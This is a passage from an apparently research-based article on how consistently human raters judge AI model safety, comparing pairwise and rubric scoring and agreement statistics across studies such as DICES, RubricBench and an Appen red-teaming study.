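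| Pair 3 | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 5, B: 4 | Tie against A |

In the first two pairs, the raters are one point apart on every response, so a weighted kappa on the scores penalizes both pairs equally. But in pair 1 the second rater scores both responses one point higher and both raters prefer A, while in pair 2 they prefer different responses. Pairwise raters with the same opinions would agree on pair 1 and disagree on pair 2.

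To compare the two methods fairly, analysts convert each rater's scores into implied preferences. The response that the rater scored higher counts as that rater's choice, and equal scores count as a tie. Analysts can then calculate the same statistic for implied preferences and for direct choices. Like pairwise comparison, the conversion removes the effect of rater severity. It also removes an advantage of scoring. When raters agree that both answers to one prompt are dreadful and both answers to another are excellent, their agreement raises the kappa for scores, but pairwise raters cannot express that agreement.

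The outcome depends partly on how many points the scale has. On a five-point scale, a rater who thinks A is slightly better may still give both responses a 4, which converts to a tie. On a scale with many points, a trivial difference in score becomes a preference. The conversion also discards the level of the scores, so raters can agree closely on implied preferences and still disagree about which responses are violations.

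### The same students, both methods

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people judge the same responses both ways. They used 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. Each item has a conversation and two possible model responses.

The raters were 33 graduate students on a computer science course at the University of Birmingham, who had an hour of training. In one task, a student scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, the student saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and recorded whether the chosen one was a little better or much better. The students did the two tasks at different times and saw the instances in a different order each time. Two students judged each instance, although that would need 1,440 judgements per task, and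 the published figures of 33 students with 40 instances each give only 1,320.

| Agreement between two students | Scored singly | Chosen directly |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the task's own scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| One has a preference, the other has none | 32% | 22% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa on preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The comparison in the first row favours scoring but is misleading. The other rows use the preferences implied by students' scores. In those rows, students who chose directly gave the same answer more often, but they also made opposite choices more often, because fewer of their disagreements involved a tie. The two methods were almost level on weighted kappa, which penalizes opposite choices more than a tie against a choice. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that people give preferences more reliably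 than scores, although developers often train models on preferences because they assume this.

The experiment is less informative about safety than the harmlessness items suggest. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the students to judge "quality" and left the word undefined to allow for personal interpretation. In one item from the dataset, a user insists on stealing a car. One response calls this illegal and dangerous and suggests Uber or Lyft, and the other explains that the law exists for a reason. Both would probably pass a safety rubric, so a student who preferred one was probably judging its tone or usefulness.

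So the students weren't really doing rubric scoring, which requires written criteria. A shared definition of harm might have raised agreement under both methods, but these results don't show which would have gained more. The published figures also combine the helpfulness and harmlessness items, which would hide any difference between them.

### How often scores and choices conflict

Since the same students did both tasks, Dsouza and Kovatchev could compare each student's scores with that student's choices. The preference implied by the scores matched the direct choice 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. In 12% of cases, the scores favoured one response but the student chose the other. In the remaining 28%, the student had a preference in one task but not in the other.

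Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that the two tasks may measure different things. But people also contradict themselves when they repeat the same task. No student did either task twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from ordinary inconsistency.

The rater seems to matter more than the method. Students agreed with themselves across the two methods (0.50) more than they agreed with another student using the same method (0.38 or 0.40). Only after removing the instances on which raters differed most do Dsouza and Kovatchev find the result they describe, that agreement across methods is the weaker of the two. Removing those instances raises agreement between raters almost by definition, to 0.61 for scoring and 0.64 for choosing. Removing them in a safety review would also be risky, because some of the largest disagreements may come from violations that only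 one rater noticed.

The students disagreed about largely different items under each method. Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item ambiguous when its two raters are at least three points apart. About 10% of items were ambiguous in the scoring task and 13% in the choosing task. The two sets overlapped by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical sets). Two unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.11, so some items were hard to agree on under both methods.

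Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. This conclusion seems too strong, because two raters are too few to identify an ambiguous item. If one rater in five would badly misjudge a response, two raters will split over it only about a third of the time. An item that is equally ambiguous under both methods could therefore easily appear on one method's list and not the other's.

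Pooling the results of both methods didn't resolve the disagreements. With four labels per instance, two from scores and two from direct choices, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for the direct choices alone.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had earlier found much more conflict between scores and choices. They asked people to score answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, on a seven-point scale, and to choose the better answer in pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. On 500 pairs, the preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice 58% of the time. Two random picks from the three options (first answer, second answer or tie) would have differed 67% of the time.

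The 58% figure probably overstates the conflict, since it counts a tie under one method and a choice under the other as a conflict. Ties in the scores were probably common, because about 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint and raters gave many of them the maximum of 7. Bansal and colleagues also found that the conflicting pairs were closer in perceived quality than the others. But ties and close calls don't explain every conflict. In one comparison, raters gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

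Scores also conflicted with choices more often for close pairs in Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*. Amazon Alexa customers had talked to a chatbot about films and then scored their own conversations from 1 to 5. Two researchers compared about 400 pairs of these conversations and chose the one that would make a user more likely to return. Their choices conflicted with the customers' scores on about a third of the pairs:

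| Difference between the customers' scores | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

When the scores differed by only one point, they predicted the researchers' choice only slightly better than chance. But the comparison changed the raters as well as the method. Each customer scored only their own conversation, so the two scores in a pair normally came from different people, and differences in how harshly they scored didn't cancel out. The customers were also generous, giving 44% of conversations a 5. An expert who looked at 50 of those gave 27 a 4 or less. The two researchers agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83, but they were specialists in chatbots, and their agreement may be due as much to their expertise as to pairwise comparison.

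### Marking errors side by side

Better evidence for showing raters two outputs at once comes from machine translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three methods with professional translators as raters:

- The translator reads one translation and marks every error, giving each a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A major error usually costs 5 points and a minor one 1.
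- The translator marks errors in the same way but sees two translations of the passage side by side.
- The translator sees two translations and records only which is better or much better, or that they are about the same.

Marking errors is much closer to rubric scoring than the students' task was, because the translators worked from detailed written criteria. Song and colleagues used 377 passages translated from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German, and mostly paired translation systems of similar quality. The same three translators judged each translation under all three methods. The researchers then converted the error scores into implied preferences and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

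| | Errors marked singly | Errors marked side by side | Ranked side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Both side-by-side methods raised agreement, but ranking raised it by only 0.02 in one language pair and by less than 0.01 in the other. The only sizeable gain came from marking errors side by side in the German translations, so the benefit seems to come from applying detailed criteria while seeing both outputs. All six values are far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. The Chinese figures exclude the 157 of 377 passages judged by one translator who marked far more errors than the others.

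The translators were also more consistent when they marked errors side by side. Two translations of one passage often share a phrase, and a translator who marks it as an error in one should mark it in the other. Translators did this for 27% of such errors in the Chinese passages and 45% in the German ones when they worked on one translation at a time, and for 68% and 79% when they saw both. Safety raters could easily make the same mistake. If a rater notices a mention of people-search websites in one checkpoint's output but misses it in another's, the checkpoints will wrongly appear to differ.

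The number of major accuracy errors that translators found in the Chinese passages also rose, from 2,120 to 3,027, when they saw two translations. Part of the increase came from errors they had previously put in another category, but a check of 50 passages found many that they had missed. The number barely changed in the German translations. Raters who see two outputs side by side might likewise catch more safety violations, so violation rates from side-by-side and single labelling may not be comparable.

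But the timing of the experiment weakens these results. The translators marked the outputs singly in 2023, while working on a different project, and judged them side by side in 2024. By then they had more practice and may have remembered some of the passages. Song and colleagues themselves write that the side-by-side methods "do not significantly increase" agreement among experts.

Agreement on rankings also fell from about 0.30 for the shortest third of passages in both languages to 0.21 in Chinese and 0.16 in German for the longest third. The longest third in German averaged about 129 words in the English source, and the translators agreed more on those passages when they marked errors in one translation at a time (0.23). Chatbot answers are often longer than these passages, so the small advantage of ranking might disappear in a safety review.

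### Which model comes out ahead

A developer comparing checkpoints wants to know which is better, and raters can disagree about many individual items without changing that answer. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the three methods produced the same winner for nine of the ten pairs of translation systems. For the tenth, ranking gave the opposite order from both kinds of error marking, but by a margin well within the noise.

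Ranking also showed a statistically significant difference, at the 5% level, between eight of the ten pairs of systems, while each kind of error marking showed one for six. This is somewhat surprising, because Song and colleagues worried that the many ties in the rankings would hide small differences. Ranking wasn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows which systems were really better. It took about 60% less time per output than marking errors singly, while marking errors side by side took about 20% more.

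Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared six methods, two of which (interviews and written comments) produced no numbers. Twenty participants judged the honesty and comprehensibility of eight short answers from four models. Five scored each answer from 1 to 5, five gave yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion, five compared answers in pairs, and five picked the best and worst of four. On the overall score, all four groups put GPT-4 first and Mistral last. The pairwise group put Luminous-Base ahead of LLaMA, while the other three put LLaMA ahead. Because each group had only five people, and no one was in more than one group, this difference could easily be due to who was in the pairwise group rather than to the method.

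The pairwise group took 61 minutes on average and the scoring group 26, because the pairwise group compared every answer with every other, making 28 pairs. Each pair took 2.2 minutes and each scored answer 3.3, so a developer who compared only matched pairs would avoid most of the extra time. Three of the five people in the pairwise group called the work tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed. Across all the methods, 45% of participants found it hard to tell whether an answer was honest, partly because they couldn't know what the model intended, and changing the method wouldn't help with a criterion like that.

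Bansal and colleagues found a case in which the judging method did affect which version won. They used GPT-3.5's judgements to train two models that pick the best of several Alpaca answers, one trained on scores and the other on pairwise choices. People then judged the selected answers against those of a reference model. When people chose between answers, the version trained on choices beat plain Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the version trained on scores beat it by 5.3. When people scored the answers, the version trained on choices led by 4 points and the version trained on scores by 5.

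The ranking of the two versions reversed, although a one-point gap is too small to count as a clear win for the version trained on scores. The improvement from training on choices changed more, and was almost three times as large when people also judged by choosing. If this holds more widely, a developer who trains a checkpoint on pairwise preferences and then tests it with pairwise comparisons will see a larger gain than rubric scores would show.

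### When the rubric is wrong

People can also apply a written rubric while choosing between two responses. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of model responses, each with a human preference label. Two annotators judged a random 100 of these pairs. They picked the preferred response 92.0% of the time when they followed rubrics written by human experts, but 61.0% of the time when they followed rubrics written by Google's Gemini model, not far above the 50% that guessing would produce.

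The experts saw only the user's request when they wrote their rubrics, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues chose unusually hard pairs, such as ones in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that pairwise verdicts were easier to flip than scores, but its judges were language models.

The 31-point drop in accuracy is far larger than the 5-point gap between methods in how often two students gave the same preference, although accuracy and agreement are different measures. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed, and they may have agreed closely even when the rubrics were poor. The annotators also never judged without a rubric, so the experiment shows the harm a bad rubric can do but doesn't measure how much a good one helps.

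Only 7% of the pairs in RubricBench concern safety, so the 100 pairs probably included about seven of them. In one of RubricBench's safety pairs, a user asks for a detailed description of a real singer's headless body. The human-written rubric requires the response to refuse, but the model-written rubric requires it to describe the neck stump and feet in detail. A rater who follows the model-written rubric therefore has to fail the refusal and pass the response that complies with the request.

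Gemini chose correctly on only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs when it used rubrics it had generated, far worse than guessing. With the human-written rubrics, it was right on about 90%. People might make fewer errors with the generated rubrics because they can notice that a criterion is absurd, but a team that lets a model draft its safety rubric should have someone check the criteria before any rater uses them.

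### What a safety experiment would need

To settle the question for safety review, the same raters would have to judge the same responses with a real safety rubric. Song and colleagues' design is a good template. Raters would label responses against the rubric one at a time, label them against the same rubric while seeing two side by side, and choose the safer of two responses using the rubric's definition of harm. Comparing the first two tasks would show what raters gain from seeing both responses, and comparing the last two would show what they gain or lose by giving one overall verdict.

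Researchers should randomize the order in which raters use the methods and leave a few weeks between them, so that practice and memory don't favour the method used last. Some raters should also repeat each method on the same responses. Without these repeats, researchers couldn't tell a conflict between methods from a rater's ordinary inconsistency, which was the problem Dsouza and Kovatchev had.

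If the responses were drawn from ordinary traffic, most pairs would consist of two safe responses, and the experiment would mainly measure how raters handle ties. The researchers would therefore need many pairs in which at least one response is a plausible violation. Some pairs should consist of a safe response and a copy with a harmful sentence added, to test validity as well as agreement.

The experiment would also have to be larger than the one with the students. If the results were independent, researchers would need about 1,500 pairs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 54% and 59% agreement. They would need somewhat fewer if raters tended to agree on the same pairs under both methods.

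The analysis should compare implied preferences with direct choices and report ties separately. It should also report how well reviewers agree on whether each response is a violation, since converting their judgements to preferences leaves this out. If side-by-side labelling did best on both measures, developers could gain the consistency of seeing two responses together and still calculate a violation rate.

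## Agreement among crowdworkers and trained annotators who score with a rubric

The same raters using the same rubric can agree closely about one model's responses and much less about another's. Van Doren and Ford (2025) found this in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, a study for Appen, which sells human annotation to AI developers. Twenty-six red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half combined an image with text, and the other half made the same requests in text alone. Four models answered every prompt, giving 2,904 responses.

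Seventeen trained annotators then scored the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them. Each response received about 16 scores. The rubric defined every level in a short phrase, such as "minor, negligible impact" for a 2. Annotators who gave a response a 1 also recorded whether it was a default refusal, meaning the model declined to engage with the request at all.

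Krippendorff's alpha was 0.799 across all responses, just under the 0.80 that Krippendorff calls good. For individual models, it ranged from 0.818 for GPT-4o to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

### Why a safer model can have a lower alpha

Claude's responses were also the safest of the four, so it would be easy to conclude that safe responses are harder to judge. The distribution of the scores suggests otherwise. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, report how often raters used each level, which makes it possible to work back from alpha to the amount of disagreement:

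| Model | Scores of 2 or more | Alpha | Variance of all scores | Variance among scores of one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.818 | 2.09 | 0.38 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.794 | 3.03 | 0.62 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.689 | 2.68 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.534 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

The last two columns are estimates that assume alpha treats the levels as numbers and a refusal as 0, which closely reproduces the overall alpha (0.796). On these estimates, raters differed least over Claude's responses. If refusals count as 1 instead, raters differed about equally over Claude's and GPT-4o's responses (0.24 and 0.23). Claude's alpha is low because nearly all its responses were harmless, so they varied little and ordinary disagreement made up a larger share of the variance. Pixtral had a higher alpha than Claude even though raters differed much more over its responses, often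 about how severe a serious harm was.

The same thing can happen between two checkpoints. If a developer trains away most of a model's violations and the same raters score it again, alpha could fall from about 0.8 to 0.5 without the raters becoming any less precise. That drop alone doesn't justify retraining the raters or rewriting the rubric. Pooling the checkpoints doesn't solve the problem, because including an old, harmful checkpoint raises the pooled alpha. A developer would do better to report alpha for each checkpoint, along with the typical gap between raters' scores for the same response.

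### How to code a refusal

Van Doren and Ford explain Claude's low alpha differently. More than half of the disagreements about its responses were between "default refusal" and "not at all harmful", which they attribute to Claude refusing more often than the other models. But in the counts Ford and colleagues later published, refusals make up 63% of GPT-4o's ratings and only 13% of Claude's. These counts contradict the text of both papers, which describes Claude as refusing more. If the counts are right, the number of refusals can't explain Claude's low alpha, since GPT-4o had more refusals and the highest alpha.

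The clarity of the refusals may matter more. When checkpoint B declined to find the ex's address but suggested sending her things through a mutual friend, one rater could reasonably call that a refusal and another a harmless answer, though neither would think it dangerous. Raters would not disagree in this way about a model that always refuses in one curt sentence.

Small choices in the analysis can make this confusion look serious. Ford and colleagues report an alpha of 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.280 for Claude, while an earlier analysis of the same ratings gave 0.818 and 0.534. The alpha for Pixtral, which rarely refused, stayed at 0.69. The most likely reason for the changes is that the later analysis treated the levels as ranks. If the levels are treated as numbers, a split between refusal (0) and harmless (1) counts one-sixteenth as much as a split between 1 and 5. With Krippendorff's distance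 for ranks, it counts almost nine-tenths as much for Claude, because most of Claude's ratings are 0 or 1.

A refusal also isn't less harmful than a harmless answer, so it doesn't belong below one on a harm scale. It seems better to ask raters two questions, whether the model declined and how harmful the response is, and to calculate agreement on each separately. A developer also needs the refusal rate by itself, because a checkpoint can lower its violation rate by refusing more.

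### New models, new raters

Ford and colleagues also gave the same prompts to the four models' successors, and 12 raters scored the responses on the same scale. The share of scores at 2 or more rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ford and colleagues conclude that safety got worse in both families.

That conclusion is less secure than one might expect from 82,256 ratings. The statistical model for refusals includes 29 participants, the sum of the two panels (17 and 12), so apparently nobody scored both generations. The analysis accounts for each rater's severity, but it can't separate a difference in average severity between the panels from a real change in the models. For GPT, the whole increase was in scores of 2, which rose from 4% to 14%, while scores of 3 or more fell from 15% to 13%. A second panel that was quicker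 to call something mildly harmful could produce this pattern. But scores of 2 or more fell for the successors of Pixtral and Qwen, so the new panel wasn't stricter about everything. Having a few raters score both generations would have made it easier to tell whether the panels or the models differed.

### Llama 2 and Gwet's AC2

*Llama 2* (2023), the technical paper for Meta's model of the same name, is an influential early report of agreement among safety raters. Three raters scored each response to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale. A score of 1 meant a severe safety violation and 2 a mild or moderate one. Scores of 3 to 5 meant no violation and differed in how helpful the response was. A response counted as a violation if at least two raters gave it a 1 or a 2.

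Meta measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 and AC2. AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered scales, and it counts near misses as partial agreement. The values ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches of ratings and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta interpreted as high agreement. Meta also noted that the values were lower for models with many violations, such as Vicuna, than for models with few.

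The formulas would largely produce this anyway, because AC1 and AC2 subtract very little for chance agreement when almost every response is safe. Two of Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores drawn at random from the whole pool would match about 80% of the time, but AC1's estimate of chance agreement is about 5%. The high AC2 for Llama 2-Chat is therefore weak evidence that raters found the same violations, and it also depends partly on whether they agreed about helpfulness.

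Alpha and AC2 can therefore move in opposite directions as a model gets safer. Of the eight models that Ford and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest AC2 (0.964) and the second-lowest alpha (0.280). A developer who tracked only one of the two statistics across checkpoints might think the raters were getting better (with AC2) or worse (with alpha).

### Many raters, little agreement

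Most reviews use three to five raters per response, too few to show how opinions are spread. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more in *DICES Dataset*. Their raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. The smaller of the two sets, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, all judged by the same 123 crowdworkers in the United States. The larger has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 of 173 raters from the United States and India.

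The DICES-350 raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. Raters could answer yes, no or unsure, and a single yes made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Agreement on these overall verdicts was very low. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) calculated alpha within groups of raters of the same age band, gender or race, and it was between 0.15 and 0.22 in every group. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha may correct too heavily for the uneven split between safe and unsafe verdicts. But a third of the verdicts were unsafe, so rare violations can't be the main reason for values this low.

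Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, analyzed verdicts from 112 of the raters on the same 350 conversations. They correlated each person's verdicts with the average of all 112, and the median correlation was 0.51. Half of the raters had correlations between 0.44 and 0.58. The average of three randomly chosen raters had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall average, and the averages of two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.95 with each other.

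These figures fit the Spearman–Brown formula well. A correlation of 0.95 between two halves of 56 raters each implies a reliability of about 0.25 for one rater. From this, the formula predicts correlations with the consensus of about 0.50 for one rater and 0.71 for three, close to the 0.51 and 0.72 that Movva and colleagues observed. But the 0.72 overstates the reliability of a three-rater panel, because it compares the panel with a nearly error-free average. Two separate panels of three would correlate only about 0.50 with each other, and a panel would need about 12 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80. Correlations also don't reflect differences in rater severity, so panels would agree even less about the violation rate.

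The average of 112 raters is very reliable, but it may still be wrong about safety. Aroyo and colleagues found that Google's trust and safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations that both groups labelled. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Part of this gap comes from the majority rule, which labels a conversation safe even if 40% of raters see a violation. A developer could lower the threshold for an unsafe verdict to, say, a third of the raters, but adding more raters would not bring the majority closer to the experts.

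### Raters' backgrounds

Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters from different backgrounds because they expected background to affect what people consider unsafe. It does, but less than one might expect from how much the raters disagreed.

Prabhakaran and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members of the group agreed with one another more than with outsiders. Age and gender alone made no significant difference. White men had the highest ratio (1.26), and they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had the lowest (0.54), so the reverse was true of them. Because the study compared many groups, some would look distinctive by chance. After correcting for this, only two of the DICES results in the study's main table remained significant: the ratio for White men and the agreement of Latina women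 with everyone else.

Gender can affect safety ratings even though it shows no effect by itself. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which combined the ratings from both DICES sets, estimated that White and South Asian women reported more safety risks than men of the same background, while Asian women reported fewer. These opposite differences partly cancel when an analyst compares all women with all men.

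Later work with more varied raters found similarly low agreement. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity judged 1,000 images that models generated from prompts. Overall agreement was 0.24. Raters were much more likely to answer "not at all harmful" when asked about harm to themselves than when asked about harm to others, so a rubric should specify whose harm counts.

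In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) give the best estimate of how much raters' backgrounds explain the differences between them. They reanalysed eight datasets of safety and offensiveness ratings, including the larger DICES set. Accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by 5.25% on average. Grouping raters by cultural zone, which classifies countries by their answers to a values survey, reduced it by 5.08%. Both reductions were statistically significant in six of the eight datasets, but most of the consistent differences between raters were unrelated to either demographics or cultural zone. Movva and colleagues compared DICES raters with GPT-4 and similarly found that raters of the same race and gender often varied as much in how well they matched the model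 as the whole pool did.

A small average effect can still matter for particular responses. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a review that ignored culture would pass roughly 10% of items that raters with some cultural backgrounds consider unsafe. Using the same mix of raters for both checkpoints keeps raters' backgrounds from distorting the comparison, but the mix may not represent the model's users.

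### Whether the usual remedies help

DICES shows that detailed questions aren't enough to produce high agreement, though teams often respond to low agreement by adding criteria. More questions may even lower agreement if one yes makes a response unsafe. With 16 questions, a rater who wrongly answers yes to each one 2% of the time, independently, would fail about 28% of safe responses. The quality of the criteria also matters, as the poor results with RubricBench's model-written rubrics showed. A team can find the weak criteria by measuring agreement on each question separately, since the overall verdict doesn't show which question caused a disagreement.

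Appen's trained annotators had an alpha of 0.80 and the DICES crowdworkers were near 0.2, but training may not explain the difference. Appen's raters scored a mixture of very harmful and plainly harmless responses, which raises alpha, and they answered one question about harm instead of 16. Training also doesn't guarantee agreement, since the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study still agreed poorly after practising together.

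Worked examples would probably help most when raters understand harm in the same way but disagree about where one code ends and the next begins, as with Claude's polite refusals. Three or four examples of partial refusals, each with the correct code, might remove much of that disagreement. They would probably help less when raters disagree about whether a response is offensive. A team can test this cheaply by giving the examples to a random half of its raters and comparing agreement within each half.

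Shortening the scale often improves agreement less than expected, because the effect depends on which levels are merged. Ford and colleagues found that raters disagreed most often between 1 and 2 on the harm scale. A pass-or-fail rule that fails anything above 1 would keep all of those disagreements. Failing only scores of 3 or more would remove them, but would also pass every mild harm. The DICES raters had only three possible answers and still agreed poorly.

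Some teams also remove unreliable raters. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 people in DICES-350, including some who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. This is sensible, but alpha was low even among the 104 who remained. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* reports that raters were also suspected if they disagreed with others unusually often. The researchers checked each suspect's answers by hand before removing anyone. Without that check, a team would raise its agreement just by removing the people who disagreed.

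### Misreading and real disagreement

Better instructions can fix a misreading, but they can't make raters agree on what is harmful. Suppose two raters disagree about checkpoint B's answer, which declined to find the ex's address but mentioned that people-search websites exist. The rater who passed it may have missed that sentence, or may have read it and decided that everybody knows about such websites, and the label would be the same either way.

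Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and bad items. In their data, Movva and colleagues found 27 conversations that GPT-4 rated as safe but most human raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for advice and the chatbot had said something innocuous, such as recommending open and honest communication in a relationship. The raters may have thought that a chatbot shouldn't give personal advice, or they may have applied one of the 16 questions too literally. Carelessness is unlikely to explain a judgement that so many people share, but a badly worded question can mislead most raters in the same way.

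A review team can separate the two causes by first asking raters a factual question, such as whether the response names a way to find the address, and then asking how harmful the response is. If raters disagree about the facts, somebody has misread the response. If they agree on the facts but not on the harm, the team could show each rater the relevant line of the rubric and ask for a second score, without revealing the other raters' scores. Raters who had misunderstood the rule would probably change their scores, while those who disagree with it might not.

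The right response to disagreement among raters depends on its cause and on the purpose of the review. A developer checking whether a checkpoint follows company policy should treat sincere disagreement with the policy as an error too, and ask raters to apply the rule even if they think it is mistaken. If the purpose is to learn whether users would feel harmed, the developer should keep the disagreement and report how many raters objected, because a response that 40% of people consider unsafe is different from one that nobody considers unsafe.

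## Agreement among specialists who score with a rubric

A developer might hire specialists to review responses about suicide or medication because a crowdworker could miss a serious clinical error. But in three recent sets of ratings, agreement between individual specialists ranged from near zero to 0.87. The rubrics, the responses and the information about the user differed greatly between the sets, and these differences probably affected agreement at least as much as who the specialists were.

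### Three psychiatrists and eight scales

The lowest figures come from the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each response, and they could see the definition of every level while they scored.

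| Scale (5 is best) | ICC, one rater | Alpha | A's mean | B's mean | C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
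| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All the single-rater ICCs fall in Cicchetti's "poor" band, and the two harm scales have two of the three lowest. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC to 0.556 for active listening, but only to 0.223 for boundaries.

A steady difference in severity between raters can make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two responses in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for boundaries as disagreement worse than chance, in which one psychiatrist scored high when the others scored low, but the psychiatrists also differed in severity. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, while A's scores were spread over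 3, 4 and 5. The published means and counts imply that differences in severity make up roughly two-thirds of the variance on this scale. Without them, the single-rater ICC would be about 0.2 to 0.3, which is still poor.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some topics than others. Their scores differed from the mean for the same response by an average of 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues report a slightly higher average for hallucinations, 0.602, although they say that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement of any category.

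The gap of 0.137 points between suicide and ADHD has a 95% confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256. This is fairly weak evidence, because each topic had only 36 responses and the two topics were near opposite ends of a list of ten. Some disagreement about ADHD may also not have shown up in the scores, because answers on that topic seldom risk serious harm and all three psychiatrists could easily give them the top harm scores. Still, a developer has no reason, based on these results, to expect specialists to agree most on the topics with the highest stakes.

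### If each psychiatrist had scored a different checkpoint

Across all eight scales, A's mean score was 4.19 and C's was 3.64. If A had scored an old checkpoint and C an equally good new one, the new checkpoint would have appeared about 0.55 points worse overall, 1.25 points less empathetic and 1.69 points worse on boundaries. But it would also have appeared 0.41 points safer on severity of harm, because C's scores on that scale were higher than A's. The developer might have wrongly concluded that the new checkpoint was safer but less empathetic.

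Correcting for each rater's overall mean would add 0.55 to all of C's scores. This would remove the false overall decline but increase the false improvement in severity of harm from 0.41 to 0.96 points. A rater can be strict about one criterion and lenient about another, so any correction has to be made separately for each scale. The real study avoided the problem because all three psychiatrists scored all four models.

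The specialists also disagreed more about some models' responses than others. On boundaries, scores for GPT-5's responses differed from their mean by an average of 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4's. On severity of harm, the specialists disagreed most about Claude's responses. Reliability measured on one checkpoint may therefore not hold for the next, especially if the new checkpoint writes in a different style.

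### The case for principled disagreement

Jafari and colleagues argue that most of this disagreement isn't measurement error. After the scoring, they interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different approaches:

- Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and didn't penalize a response for missing a chance to help more.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and never ask again.
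- Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context. C also wanted the model to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, since it couldn't know how isolated the user was or whom they could turn to.

Jafari and colleagues consider all three approaches clinically reasonable and doubt that more discussion would resolve the differences. If the psychiatrists did agree, it might be only because of group pressure, and at least one would have to give up a defensible view. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and there may be no correct answer for them to find.

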